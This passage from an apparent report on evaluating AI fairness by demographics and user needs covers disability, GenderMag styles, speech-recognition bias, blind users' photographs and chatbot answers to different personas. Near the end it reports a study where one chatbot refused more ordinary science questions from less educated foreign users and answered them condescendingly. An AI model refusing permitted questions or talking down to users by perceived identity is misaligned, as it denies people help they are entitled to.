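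A test with 10,000 users has fewer than three people per cell on average, and each additional yes-or-no question halves that number. People are also spread unevenly across the cells. If 10% of users lack each ability, independently of the others, 53% of users have all six. These roughly 5,300 people share 60 cells, with nearly 90 in each if ages, genders and languages are evenly mixed. The other 4,700 are spread over 3,780 cells, an average of just over one person per cell. The test therefore gives the least information about people who lack at least one ability, the group for which an evaluator would most want separate scores.

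As a compromise, evaluators can combine only two characteristics at a time. The same nine characteristics form 36 pairs with 251 cells in total, and an average cell holds about 1,400 of the 10,000 users. Even a cell for people who lack two particular abilities would have about 100. An evaluator who stops at pairs will miss problems that appear only when three characteristics coincide, and a few of the 251 scores will look bad by chance. Evaluators can also merge categories, as Buolamwini and Gebru did with the six skin types, or use statistical methods that estimate results for very small groups using information from larger ones.

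### People with disabilities

Disability is often a single category in law and in surveys, but disabled people may have little in common as users of AI. In *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities* (2019), Guo, Kamar and colleagues went through the main types of AI system and asked which disabilities might cause each one to fail. Speech recognition may fail people with dysarthria, a condition that makes speech unclear. A wheelchair user with a clear voice may have no trouble with it, but may be at risk from a self-driving car whose pedestrian detector was trained without images of wheelchairs. Fraud detection may flag people who take unusually long to complete a form, which could affect users of screen readers, people with dyslexia and people who operate a computer with a single switch. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that much of this is hypothesis, because they had evidence for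 only some combinations of system and disability and reasoned by analogy about others.

Some people within the category "people with disabilities" need opposite things. Guo and colleagues point out that people with cognitive disabilities may need a synthetic voice to speak slowly, whereas people with visual impairments may find the usual rate too slow. In a hypothetical test with 50 people from each group, a voice assistant fixed at a slow speed works for 45 of the people with cognitive disabilities and 15 of those with visual impairments. At a fast speed, the numbers are reversed. The score for "people with disabilities" is 60% at both speeds, but switching speeds changes the result for at least 60 of the 100 people.

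A single score for disabled people is also an average, so it depends on whom the evaluator recruited. If 90 of the 100 testers had visual impairments, perhaps because a blind people's organisation helped to find them, the fast version would score 84% and the slow one 36%.

Splitting the category into types of disability helps only up to a point. Guo and colleagues describe disability as having a "long tail" of very many rare conditions, and some people have several at once. A person's abilities can also vary within a day, for example when medication for a tremor wears off, so the same tester may get different results in the morning and the evening. Guo and colleagues wonder whether anyone could know that a test had covered every relevant community.

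Finding out who belongs to these groups is also a problem. Morris (2020), in *AI and Accessibility*, warns that people with rare disabilities are easy to identify even in anonymised data, which gives them a reason to withhold their information. Researchers can sometimes infer a disability without asking. Morris and her colleagues inferred blindness from Twitter profiles and activity, and another team inferred Parkinson's disease from mouse movements. Insurers or employers could use the same methods to discriminate against people who never disclosed a disability.

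Asking other people to stand in for disabled users does not work well either. A blindfolded sighted person is much less skilled at getting by without sight than someone who has been blind for years, so a test with blindfolded volunteers could make a usable product look unusable. Morris also describes researchers who needed examples of what people say through speech-generating devices and asked online workers to imagine being disabled. The workers wrote stereotyped requests for water and lifts to the doctor, whereas people who use such devices also want to talk about their hobbies.

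The broad category still has uses. A regulator may need to know whether disabled people as a class fare worse, and a low score is a reason to look further. But a developer setting the speed of a synthetic voice needs to know which users want it fast and which want it slow, and even people with the same diagnosis may differ on that.

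## Dividing users by need

An evaluator can also divide users by what they need from a system, for example by whether they need a synthetic voice to speak slowly or quickly.

### What counts as a need

A 72-year-old woman with macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision, wants to pay a gas bill through her bank's chatbot and likes short answers. Her age puts her in a demographic group, macular degeneration is her diagnosis, paying the bill is her task, and short answers are her preference. Her need is to get the chatbot's answers without reading text at ordinary size, for example by hearing them or greatly enlarging them.

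A need is what the product has to do for a user, and the user's diagnosis often doesn't determine it. Someone in the early stages of macular degeneration may read ordinary text without trouble, while someone with healthy eyes who has left her glasses at home may not. Needs also vary with the task. The woman without her glasses needs no special help from a telephone helpline, because a phone call doesn't require her to read.

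Needs and preferences are harder to tell apart. One test is to remove a feature and see whether the person still succeeds. A customer who can pay her bill despite long answers only prefers short ones, whereas a customer with a brain injury who loses track after two sentences needs them. The result depends on the threshold for success, though. A bank that counts a payment as successful even if it took 40 minutes will find few needs among its customers.

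Many needs are functional, meaning they depend on what a person can do in a given situation. Examples include needing to use a system without sight or with one hand. Other needs depend on what a person knows or how they approach technology, and these are harder to list.

### Permanent, temporary and situational needs

A functional need can last for life or for a few minutes. Microsoft's examples are a person with one arm, a person with an injured wrist and a parent holding a baby. *Draft EN 301 549 V4.1.0* (2025), from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), similarly notes that differences in ability "may be permanent, temporary or situational". An older wording, preserved in GPII's *Functional Performance Statements*, had "ability impairments" instead of "differences in ability". The draft's term better describes the parent holding a baby.

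The three people have the same need but different levels of skill. Someone who has had one arm for decades has worked out how to do most things with it, and may own equipment that helps. The person with the injured wrist is a beginner, and the parent can put the baby down. Because they share the need, an evaluator could ask any of them to look for a button that takes two hands to press, and they would find it. But the parent's success rate is a poor estimate of the one-armed person's, just as blindfolded volunteers are poor substitutes for blind people.

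### Lists of needs in standards

Evaluators can start with the functional needs listed in clause 4 of EN 301 549, the European accessibility standard for information and communication technology, which includes websites, apps, phones and ticket machines. The clause describes how a product should work for people with different abilities. Version 4.1.1 came out on 2 September 2026, according to *EN 301 549 v4.1.1 is final!* (Luken, 2026). The 2021 version stays in force until the European Commission cites the new one in its Official Journal, which Ireland's National Disability Authority expects on 16 December.

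Clause 4 of the November 2025 draft has eleven items. For each item, the right-hand column below adds an invented AI product that would fall short.

| Item in clause 4 | What the product must offer | A product that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| No vision | A way to use it without sight | A chatbot that answers with undescribed charts |
| Limited vision | Features that help people use the sight they have | Small grey text that users can't enlarge |
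| No perception of colour | A visual mode that does not rely on colour | A chatbot that marks doubtful claims only in red |
| No hearing | A way to use it without hearing | A voice assistant with no on-screen text |
| Limited hearing | Enhanced audio | A synthetic voice at one fixed volume |
| Little or no speech | A way to use it without speaking | A smart speaker that takes only spoken commands |
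| Limited manipulation or strength | Alternatives to grasping, pinching or pressing two things at once | A microphone button that users must hold down |
| Limited reach | Controls within everyone's reach | An AI information kiosk with a high touchscreen |
| Photosensitive seizures | A default mode that minimises triggers | A video generator that plays flashing clips unprompted |
| Limited cognition, language or learning | Features that make it simpler to understand and use | A chatbot that can't shorten or simplify an answer |
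| Privacy | Equal privacy for people who use accessibility features | A banking assistant that reads passwords aloud |

Under most of the items, a product that makes a certain demand must also offer a way around it. Each of these items therefore describes a possible mismatch between product and person, without mentioning any diagnosis.

Clause 4 used to contain "functional performance statements", which the Government of Canada's purchasing document *Appendix 1 to Annex F ICT Accessibility Requirements* calls explanatory and non-testable. The draft renames them "criteria" and says what a product "shall" do, but the detailed tests are still in later clauses. The criteria carry some legal weight of their own. If a company finds that a technical requirement hinders innovation, the European Accessibility Act lets it use another solution that satisfies the Act's similar list, as the Centre for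 Excellence in Universal Design's *Functional Performance Criteria* explains. Makers of new kinds of AI product may well want this option.

According to one of the draft's notes, if a product has a special mode for some need, people with that need must be able to switch it on. Testers could easily miss this. For example, a voice assistant that offers typing only after the user says "keyboard on" is useless to someone who cannot speak.

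Checking the items one at a time can also mislead. Suppose an assistant has a speech-only mode, which works without sight, and a mode with only on-screen text, which works without hearing. It passes both items, but a deafblind person can use neither mode. The draft acknowledges that the right solution for people with several needs depends on the combination.

For AI systems, the list has two larger gaps. First, it covers whether a suitable mode exists, but not how well that mode must perform. A voice assistant that also accepts typing passes the item on speech even if its speech recognition fails everyone who stammers. Second, the item on cognition, language and learning groups very different people under one vague instruction, although understanding the answer is most of what a chatbot's user has to do.

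The international standard ISO/IEC 29138-1 catalogues what it calls user accessibility needs, mainly for standards writers and product designers. An evaluator can use it as a second source of needs to check, but still has to supply the tasks and the threshold.

### GenderMag's problem-solving styles

Two people with the same eyesight, hearing and dexterity may have very different experiences with a new AI feature. One tries every button, while the other wants to know what the feature will do with her files before she uses it. GenderMag (Gender Inclusiveness Magnifier) is a method for finding software problems that arise from such differences. It uses five problem-solving styles, or ways of approaching unfamiliar technology. Its developers cut a longer list to these five so that software teams without social scientists could use the method. Each style is a range, and the method gives names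 to the people at the ends.

| Style | "Abi" end | "Tim" end |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to risk | Avoids risk | Tolerates risk |
| Computer self-efficacy (confidence in one's ability to succeed with computers) | Lower than peers | Higher than peers |
| Motivation | Uses technology to get a task done | Enjoys technology for its own sake |
| Information processing | Gathers a lot of information before acting | Acts on the first promising piece |
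| Learning | Follows a process | Tinkers |

Risk here includes wasted time, poor work and lost privacy. A third persona, Pat, mixes styles, as do most real people. The name GenderMag comes from research in which women, on average, were closer to Abi and men closer to Tim.

Some of what the method finds is closer to preference than need, because a cautious person can often use a product that makes her uneasy. But a style can produce a need. If she won't press a button until she knows what it does, she needs an explanation to use the feature at all.

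### Experiments on 16 pairs of AI products

Anderson, Noa Guevara and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of AI products by problem-solving style, reported in *Measuring User Experience Inclusivity in Human-AI Interaction via Five User Problem-Solving Styles*. They started from 18 published guidelines for designing AI features, such as making clear what the system can do. For each guideline, they described two imaginary products, one that followed it and one that broke it. In one pair, an AI design helper offers unwanted suggestions for a slide. One version has a button that hides them, and the other has no way to get rid of them.

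Participants were US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each read one pair of descriptions in random order and rated both products on ten seven-point scales, including how much they would feel in control, how useful the product would be and whether they would trust it. They also filled in a questionnaire on the five styles. Two experiments failed because participants did not notice the intended difference between the products. Excluding these and some inattentive participants left 16 experiments and 1,016 people.

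The analysis focuses on attitude to risk. In each experiment, Anderson and colleagues added up each person's answers to the risk questions and split the participants at the median score. "Risk-averse" therefore means more cautious than the others in the same experiment. The same person might count as risk-averse among programmers and risk-tolerant among people who rarely use computers.

Ten ratings in each of 16 experiments make 160 outcomes. An outcome counted as improved for a risk group if its members rated the product that followed the guideline significantly higher, meaning by more than chance would easily explain.

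| Result of following the guideline | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| Improved for both risk groups | 75 |
| Improved for the risk-averse only | 13 |
| Improved for the risk-tolerant only | 27 |
| Improved for neither | 44 |
| Worsened for the risk-tolerant | 1 |
| Total | 160 |

The guidelines usually helped somebody and almost never did harm, but the cases where they didn't help everybody are more useful to a designer. In one experiment, the product that followed the guideline held back email notifications when the user was busy. Risk-tolerant participants rated it higher on nine of the ten scales, but risk-averse participants did so on only four. Eight of the 31 risk-averse participants, compared with four of the 37 risk-tolerant ones, wrote that they worried about their work or privacy, since software has to monitor what people do to detect when they are busy.

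Five of the 16 products learned from the user's own data, and risk-averse users rarely gained from any of them. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the makers of these products explain what else they use the data for and how long they keep it. They also conclude that control matters to both groups, because the five guidelines with the most gains all gave users more of it. This conclusion is less convincing, because one of the five concerns social bias, which has little to do with control, and the guideline on global controls is not among them.

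Grouping users by the other styles changed which group gained more. People who use technology to get things done were the only ones to gain on 24 outcomes, compared with 14 for people who enjoy technology for its own sake. This reverses the pattern for risk, where the Tim end did better. An evaluator who measured only one style would misjudge which users were missing out.

### How far to trust the split by risk

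Participants in these experiments read a paragraph and predicted how they would feel, without using a product. People may be more or less forgiving of a real design helper that keeps interrupting them. All the products were office software, and all the participants lived in the United States.

The number of tests is also a concern. Two risk groups and 160 outcomes make 320 tests, and about 16 would be significant by chance if the guidelines had no effect. The main text does not correct for this. Anderson and colleagues argue that they had planned every comparison in advance, and they put corrected results in an appendix. Chance can't explain the overall benefit, since 191 of the 320 tests were significant, but it could easily explain a few individual results.

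A bigger problem is the size of the groups. Each experiment had 26 to 35 risk-averse people and 30 to 37 risk-tolerant ones, with averages of about 29 and 34. Suppose that following a guideline helps both groups equally, by 0.4 standard deviations. A test on 29 people would detect this about 55% of the time, and a test on 34 people about 62% of the time. If the two tests are independent, 49% of outcomes would improve "only" for one group, even though the groups respond identically:

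- only the risk-tolerant: 0.62 × 0.45 = 28%
- only the risk-averse: 0.55 × 0.38 = 21%

In the actual experiments, the share was 25% (40 of 160). An entry in one of the "only" rows is therefore weak evidence that the groups differ, and part of the 27-to-13 lead could come from the larger number of risk-tolerant participants. The pattern for products that learn from personal data is better supported, because it recurs in several experiments and matches what participants wrote.

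Anderson and colleagues also compared the two groups' ratings of the better products directly. They found no significant difference on 129 of the 160 outcomes, while 28 favoured the risk-tolerant and 3 the risk-averse. Because the groups were small, moderate differences could have gone undetected on many of the 129.

### Three product teams look for bugs

Questionnaires show that some users are unhappy, but a team also has to find the cause in the product. *"Over-the-Hood" AI Inclusivity Bugs* (Anderson, Moussaoui and colleagues, 2026) followed three teams that used GenderMag on their own AI products. One product explained the moves of an AI that plays a board game similar to tic-tac-toe, another predicted when frost would damage wine grapes, and the third was a prototype for scheduling irrigation.

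All three teams chose Abi and gave her or him a suitable background. The irrigation team's Abi was a 49-year-old farm manager. For each step in using the product, the team asked whether Abi would think of taking it, would take it, and would know afterwards that it had been right. Whenever the answer was "no" or "maybe", the team wrote down why. If the reason involved both the AI's output and one of Abi's styles, the researchers counted the problem as an AI inclusivity bug.

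The teams found 83 bugs of six types and fixed 47.

| Type of bug | Found | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The user can't interpret the AI's output | 27 | 14 |
| The user can't see how the output relates to the input | 9 | 7 |
| The user sees no reason to look at the output | 19 | 10 |
| The output has too little detail | 9 | 4 |
| The user doesn't know what to do about the output | 12 | 8 |
| The user can't tell what has changed | 7 | 4 |

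The fixes were mostly simple. The game team added a legend to a confusing chart, after deciding that a risk-averse person would not spend time on it if she might learn nothing from it. The irrigation team had used a plain blue rectangle to show the right time to water, and replaced it with a picture of a dripping tap.

In the first five sessions the teams found 54 bugs, but nobody considered that Abi might not believe the AI. The researchers then changed the questions so that a team had to say what Abi would do if she believed the output and what she would do if she doubted it. The frost team discovered that a grower who doubted a prediction had nothing to click on. A member of the team said it had never occurred to them that a user might not trust the system.

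This is good evidence that the method gives developers problems they can act on. It is weaker evidence that the bugs exclude particular people, because the teams were predicting the behaviour of a fictional character. A chart without a legend, for example, probably confuses Tim as well as Abi. No team repeated the exercise with Tim, so the study can't show which bugs were specific to Abi. It also didn't compare the method with an ordinary usability review, and only the game team's fixes were tested with users.

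### Prompts to think harder

An improvement that works on average may help some kinds of users more than others. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) studied people's habit of accepting an AI's advice even when it is wrong. They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrates for a similar-tasting one with fewer. A simulated AI offered suggestions and explanations, and was right about the ingredient 75% of the time.

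Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first: they had to click to see the suggestion, make their own choice before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds. When the AI was wrong, 27% of answers in these three designs identified the right ingredient to remove, compared with 8% when the suggestion appeared immediately. (People with no AI at all managed 49%.)

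Buçinca and colleagues then split participants at the median by "need for cognition", which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. This is a personality trait, not a need in the sense used here. The figures below are for the questions the AI got wrong.

| | Suggestion shown immediately | Designs that prompt thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, people who enjoy effortful thinking | 8% | 29% |
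| Right ingredient removed, people who enjoy it less | 9% | 26% |
| Removal and replacement both right, people who enjoy effortful thinking | 2% | 11% |
| Removal and replacement both right, people who enjoy it less | 3% | 6% |

In this experiment, the prompts made both halves much better at spotting the ingredient, by 21 percentage points for people who enjoy thinking and 17 for the others. The others' gain on the stricter measure was small and not significant. Anderson and colleagues overstate the result when they cite it as showing that the prompts benefited only people who enjoy thinking. Buçinca and colleagues summarize the result as the prompts helping those people more than the others, which is a fair description of the averages. But they tested each half separately, so it isn't certain that the two halves gained by different amounts.

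They chose this trait over race or gender because earlier research had linked it to how people deal with demanding software. The choice also led them to a possible remedy, which is to give stricter prompts to people less inclined to think unprompted. Those people didn't mind the prompts, but people who enjoy thinking liked and trusted the designs with prompts less than the ordinary ones.

### Do needs suggest better repairs than demographics?

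Anderson and colleagues make the general case for dividing users this way. Developers who learn that their product serves women worse than men know they have a problem but not what to change. One of the researchers recalls software professionals asking, "what am I supposed to do, paint it pink?" If developers learn instead that the product serves cautious people badly, they can explain the risks more clearly or make actions easier to undo. Those changes would also help cautious men, whom developers might overlook if they designed for women.

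A report by demographic group can also make a problem look smaller than it is. In the 16 experiments, 277 of 526 women (53%) had at least three of the five Abi styles, as did 173 of 475 men (36%). Suppose a product works for everyone with fewer than three Abi styles and for nobody else. It would work for 47% of women and 64% of men, a gap of about 16 points. A report by style would show a gap of 100 points and would be much more useful to developers deciding whom to interview.

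The argument is right about many usability problems, but the evidence for it is weaker than it may seem. By the researchers' count, the results on risk suggested improvements for seven of the 16 products, but they didn't build the improved products to test them. In their main example, a product that told users about changes to an AI email feature, the effect of following the guideline differed more by gender than by attitude to risk. It made men feel more certain, by 0.59 standard deviations, but the effect on women was much smaller (0.18) and not significant. The effects were about 0.4 for risk-tolerant users and 0.3 for risk-averse users. If risk aversion fully explained the gender gap, the gap between these two groups should have been wider than the gap between men and women.

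Dividing users by need also requires someone to think of the need first. Abi's designers did not think of a user who disbelieves an AI, and the problem stayed hidden until the teams changed the questions. Comparing demographic groups can reveal a failure whose cause nobody has guessed. Gender Shades revealed one in face analysis, and researchers still don't fully know its cause.

### When identity itself triggers the failure

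The most serious objection to reporting by need alone is that some systems fail people because of who they are or appear to be. Suppose an employer uses AI to choose a shortlist from 1,000 equally qualified applicants, 800 with names typical of the majority and 200 with names typical of a minority. Because of the names, the system shortlists 50% of the first group and 30% of the second. One applicant in ten in each group uses a screen reader.

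| | Applicants | Shortlisted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen-reader users | 100 | 46 | 46% |
| Everyone else | 900 | 414 | 46% |
| Majority names | 800 | 400 | 50% |
| Minority names | 200 | 60 | 30% |

A report that divides users by need would show no gap. Adding more needs wouldn't reveal the gap unless one of them were more common among people with minority names, and even then the report would suggest the wrong cause.

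Every applicant needs a system that ignores their name, and this one fails to meet that need for one group, so an evaluator who divides users by need would still have to compare names to find the failure. The word "need" also fits badly because the applicants don't use the system. The employer does, and it may work well for him. People whose faces are in a police database don't use the system that searches it either.

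Only some problems with dialect can be described as user needs. If a voice assistant can't understand a speaker's dialect, an evaluator can reasonably list "understands my dialect" as a need, and the fix is to collect more recordings of that dialect. But an AI essay marker might understand a dialect and still give essays written in it lower marks for the same content. The student has no difficulty using the system, so no list of functional needs would include this problem. The field study of the three teams deliberately left out biases of this kind, which come from the training data or the model rather than from what users see on the screen.

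Dividing users by identity can sometimes point to a fix as directly as dividing them by need. If a hiring system gives consistent answers to identical job applications, a tester can submit the same application under two names and attribute any change in the result to the name. The employer can then hide names from the system, though the system may still infer an applicant's group from a school or club.

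## What tests of speech recognition, image description and chatbots have found

Tests of speech recognition give the clearest evidence, because testers can play the same recordings to each product and compare its output with a correct transcript. Tests of image description and chatbots are harder to interpret, partly because questions often have no single correct answer and many chatbot tests use invented users.

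### How word error rate works

The usual formula for word error rate is (S + D + I) / N, where S, D and I are the numbers of words the system substituted, deleted and inserted, and N is the number of words in a human transcript. The rate can exceed 100% because a system can insert any number of words.

Word error rate counts every error equally, even if some matter more than others. Zheng, Phukon and colleagues (2025), in *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge*, give the example of someone who says "how do you spell exercise". One system wrote "how do you feel exercise", which has one error in five words, or 20%. Another wrote "how to spell exercise", which has a substitution and a deletion, or 40%, but a voice assistant could act on it. A separate score for preserved meaning gave the first transcript 42% and the second 90%. Across 29 systems, however, the two measures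 had a correlation of −0.96, so they nearly always agreed on which systems were better.

### Black and white speakers in the United States

The best-known test of speech recognition by race is now mainly of historical interest. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke, Nam and colleagues ran recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans through products from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They cut the interviews into snippets of 5 to 50 seconds and matched 2,141 snippets from Black speakers with the same number from white speakers by age, gender and snippet length.

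The average word error rate across the five products was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's product made the fewest errors (27% and 15%) and Apple's the most (45% and 23%). The average rate was 41% for Black men, 30% for Black women, 21% for white men and 17% for white women.

The researchers counted a transcript as unusable if its error rate was above 50%. By this measure, 23% of the snippets from Black speakers failed, compared with 1.6% of those from white speakers. The failure rate was 14 times as high for Black speakers, although their average error rate was less than twice as high. This can happen because few snippets from white speakers were near the threshold, while a moderately higher error rate pushed many from Black speakers over it. Comparing average error rates can therefore hide a large difference in how often a system is usable for each group.

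To find the cause, Koenecke and colleagues compared 206 short phrases, such as "and my mother was a", that a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had both said. The average error rate was still about twice as high for the Black speakers, at 19% against 10%. The products therefore had trouble with pronunciation and rhythm rather than with vocabulary or grammar.

Error rates also varied among Black speakers. The median was 38% in Princeville, North Carolina, and 31% in Washington, DC, but only 20% in Rochester, New York, close to the 18% for white speakers in Sacramento. A linguist counted features of African American Vernacular English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, in 150 of the snippets. The linguist found about 19 features per 100 words in Princeville, 9 in Washington and 5 in Rochester, the same order as the error rates. Only 13 speakers came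 from Rochester, so the city's result is uncertain, but it suggests that dialect explains the errors better than race does.

All the white speakers lived in California and all the Black speakers in the East, so regional accents could account for part of the gap. Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, avoided this problem by using 16 speakers from Washington State, four from each of four ethnic groups. (ChicanX is the paper's term for people of Mexican descent, and the Yakama are a Native American people.) The speakers read out single words inside a fixed sentence. These were the word error rates:

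| Product | White | African American | Yakama | ChicanX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7% | 9% | 12% | 13% |
| Apple | 14% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Google | 16% | 26% | 23% | 21% |
| IBM | 21% | 21% | 23% | 35% |
| Mean | 15% | 20% | 21% | 23% |

IBM's product had no gap between Black and white speakers, and Amazon's had a gap of only two points, although Scott and colleagues describe the gaps as consistent across the systems. Each group had four people, so one unusual voice can change a result considerably. In many cases, the choice of product mattered more than the speaker's group. For example, Black speakers had a lower error rate with Amazon's product than white speakers did with any of the other three.

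This paper appeared in 2025 but tested products from 2022. Neither study can show how large the gap is in the products people use now.

### People with dysarthria

Speech recognition has improved more slowly for people with dysarthria, whose poor control of their speech muscles makes their speech unclear. According to Zheng and colleagues, the lowest error rate on dysarthric speech fell by a factor of three between 2008 and 2023, while the lowest rate for other speakers fell by a factor of five, so the relative gap widened.

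One reason was a lack of recordings. The largest suitable public collection in English had only 16 speakers. The Speech Accessibility Project at the University of Illinois has since recorded many more people, and in 2025 it ran a competition using 415 hours of speech from 524 of them. The speakers had had a stroke or had Parkinson's disease, Down syndrome, cerebral palsy or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement.

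The final test used speakers and sentences that were not in the training data, with 50 speakers in all. OpenAI's Whisper large-v2, a free general-purpose recogniser, had a word error rate of 17.8%. The winning team reached 8.1% by training a public Nvidia model on the project's recordings. Twelve of the 22 teams beat Whisper. A later version of Whisper, large-v3, had a higher error rate, 22.8%, so a developer can't assume that an upgrade will help these speakers.

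The 8.1% is an average over very different people. People with Parkinson's disease supplied 76% of the test recordings, because the project recruited only them for most of 2023. Zheng and colleagues could not report separate results for people with Down syndrome, cerebral palsy or a stroke, because too few of them were in the final test. Most of the recordings were also fairly easy to understand. *Augmenting Dysarthric Speech Severity Assessment with MOS Supervision* (2026) shows that speech therapists gave most of them the mildest rating on a seven-point scale for loss of intelligibility.

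Zheng and colleagues compared speakers with Parkinson's disease to speakers with ALS. The table gives each group's average error rate per speaker and the standard deviation, in percentage points, to show how much speakers differed.

| | Parkinson's disease | ALS |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2, average | 18.5% | 16.3% |
| Whisper large-v2, standard deviation | 19.3 | 10.3 |
| Winning system, average | 9.6% | 5.1% |
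| Winning system, standard deviation | 14.0 | 3.3 |

With Whisper, error rates differed little between the two groups and far more among people with the same diagnosis. The winning system halved the average for Parkinson's disease, but the standard deviation is larger than the average, so some speakers must still have had very poor results. For example, a group in which nine people in ten had an error rate of 5% and the tenth had one of 51% would have almost exactly this average and standard deviation. The actual distribution may be different, but a developer who reads only "9.6% for Parkinson's disease" would have no reason to look for such people.

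The competition's scoring was also generous. It capped the error rate for any recording at 100%. It compared each transcript with two human versions, one with hesitations and repetitions and one without, and used the better score.

### People who stammer

The two human versions are especially important for people who stammer. If someone says "I I I want to go home" and the system writes "I want to go home", the transcript has two deletions against the seven words spoken, an error rate of 29%, but no errors against the five words intended. A transcript of all seven words would have an error rate of 0% against the words spoken and 40% against the words intended. A speech therapist may want the full version, while someone dictating an email wants the clean one, so an evaluator has to know what the user needs before counting errors.

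Stammering also takes several forms, and each can cause a different failure. *STEAMROLLER* (2026) lists blocks (in which no sound comes out), prolonged sounds, repeated sounds, repeated words or phrases, and interjections. For example, a voice assistant might mistake a block for the end of a command, and word error rate would then show only that the remaining words were missing.

Recent work gives a better idea of which kinds of disfluency are difficult to transcribe than of how many people a product fails. *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition* (2026) found that transcription was 73–78% accurate for interrupted or repeated phrases but only 30–56% accurate for interrupted or repeated words and parts of words. The number of disfluencies was a poor guide to how many errors a speaker had. The speaker with the most disfluencies had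 about an average number of errors, while the speaker with the second most, largely within words, had the most errors. The study did not recruit its speakers for having a stammer, so these figures are only a limited indication of what people who stammer would experience.

*STEAMROLLER* tests speech recognition on computer-generated stammering. Generated audio lets researchers compare the same sentence with and without a stammer, which is hard to do with real speakers. But a system could do well on this test and still fail someone whose blocks are longer than the generated ones, or who avoids difficult words and rephrases halfway through a sentence.

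### What race and speech need each revealed

The 35% for Black speakers and the 17.8% for people with dysarthria do not show that the products served Black speakers worse. Koenecke and colleagues tested commercial products from around 2019 on conversation, while the competition used a newer recogniser, a mixture of read and spontaneous speech, and more lenient scoring.

The comparison by race showed that some ordinary speakers, whom nobody would have listed as having special needs, were getting much worse results. A further comparison by dialect suggested why. The tests on dysarthria started from a known need, so it was no surprise that they found a problem. They were more useful for showing that developers can reduce it, since 290 hours of suitable recordings were enough to cut the error rate by more than half.

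In both cases, the label was too broad to predict how well the system would work for a particular person. Black speakers in Rochester had results like those of white Californians, and results for people with Parkinson's disease ranged from good to poor. A product team would learn more by testing with people who speak a particular dialect, or whose speech is hard for strangers to understand.

### Photographs taken by blind people

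Blind people use AI systems to describe photographs and answer questions about them, such as what is in a tin or whether a shirt has a stain. The usual test images come from the web, where sighted people have chosen what to photograph and publish. A blind photographer can't check the screen, so the picture may be blurred, dark or upside down, and the label may be on the other side of the tin. The photographer also wants information rather than a good picture. A system can therefore do well on web images and still be unreliable for blind users.

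Researchers can test this directly with VizWiz, the first collection of photographs taken by visually impaired people. *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (2025) tested several publicly available models on it. The table gives results for two of them, from Meta and Microsoft. The caption scores, called RefCLIPScore, are calculated by software that measures how closely a caption matches both the image and captions written by people. The other rows give accuracy in answering questions about the photographs.

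| | Llama 3.2 Vision | Phi-3.5 Vision |
|---|---|---|
| Caption score, original set | 75.0 | 71.9 |
| Caption score, culturally specific images | 72.8 | 62.6 |
| Accuracy on questions, original set | 52.9% | 59.0% |
| Accuracy on questions, multilingual set | 29.6% | 36.5% |

The paper calls the caption scores relatively good, but they are hard to interpret. A score of 75 doesn't mean that 75% of captions are correct or useful. "A tin on a kitchen counter" might match a photograph closely without telling the user whether the tin holds soup or dog food. The accuracy figures are closer to what a user needs to know, and both models got more than 40% of the answers wrong. Llama scored higher on captions, but Phi gave more correct answers.

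Accuracy fell by more than 22 points on the multilingual set, so a blind person who doesn't use English may get much less accurate answers than the main result suggests. The paper also tested captions on 324 photographs from 60 cultures, chosen because their earlier captions had missed something cultural. Phi's score fell by 9 points and Llama's by 2. Google's PaliGemma wrote the best captions, but it was probably trained on VizWiz data, so its lead may not carry over to new photographs.

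These models date from 2024, and newer ones are much more capable. The results also don't show how much of the difficulty comes from the quality of the photographs. An evaluator could test this by asking the same questions about the same objects, using photographs taken by blind people and by sighted people.

### The same question from different users

Chatbots can answer the same question differently depending on who the user seems to be. To test for this, researchers ask a question many times and change only the clues about the user. They can add a short description of the user or reword the question as different people might write it.

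Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, used descriptions. They put a short autobiography before each of 1,000 multiple-choice science questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude Opus and Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. In their most carefully controlled experiment, the autobiographies had the same hobbies and very similar wording, and differed in education and country. These were the shares of science questions that each model answered correctly:

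| User description | GPT-4 | Claude Opus | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 95.6% | 88.7% |
| American, more educated | 95.4% | 94.1% | 67.4% |
| Iranian, more educated | 96.0% | 94.8% | 77.0% |
| American, less educated | 96.2% | 91.7% | 74.3% |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4% | 69.3% | 66.0% |

Claude's result is an example of an intersectional failure. Compared with when it had no user description, its accuracy was 1 point lower for the more educated Iranian and 4 points lower for the less educated American, but 26 points lower for the less educated Iranian. Some of Claude's failures were refusals. Across the main experiments, it refused 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 4% when it had no description. It refused questions on topics including nuclear power and female health. The researchers judged its language condescending, patronising or mocking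 in 44% of cases involving less educated users.

The other two models did not follow the same pattern. GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed. Llama did badly with every description, including that of the more educated American, so any autobiography seems to have lowered its accuracy. But on the questions about misconceptions, Llama did better with the less educated Iranian's description (50%) than with none (44%). In a separate experiment with different autobiographies, all three models were less accurate on these questions for less educated users and for non-native speakers. The size and even the direction of the effect depended on the model, the questions and the description, although the paper's title suggests a general tendency.

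Poole-Dayan and colleagues concede that their descriptions were caricatures. In one, a Russian villager named Alexei talks about fishing and old cars in broken English. Few people introduce themselves this way before asking a science question, though chatbots that remember earlier conversations may hold similar information. The three models tested are also long out of date. The study is good evidence that a chatbot can give worse answers to some users, but each new model has to be tested separately.

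### Writing in a second language

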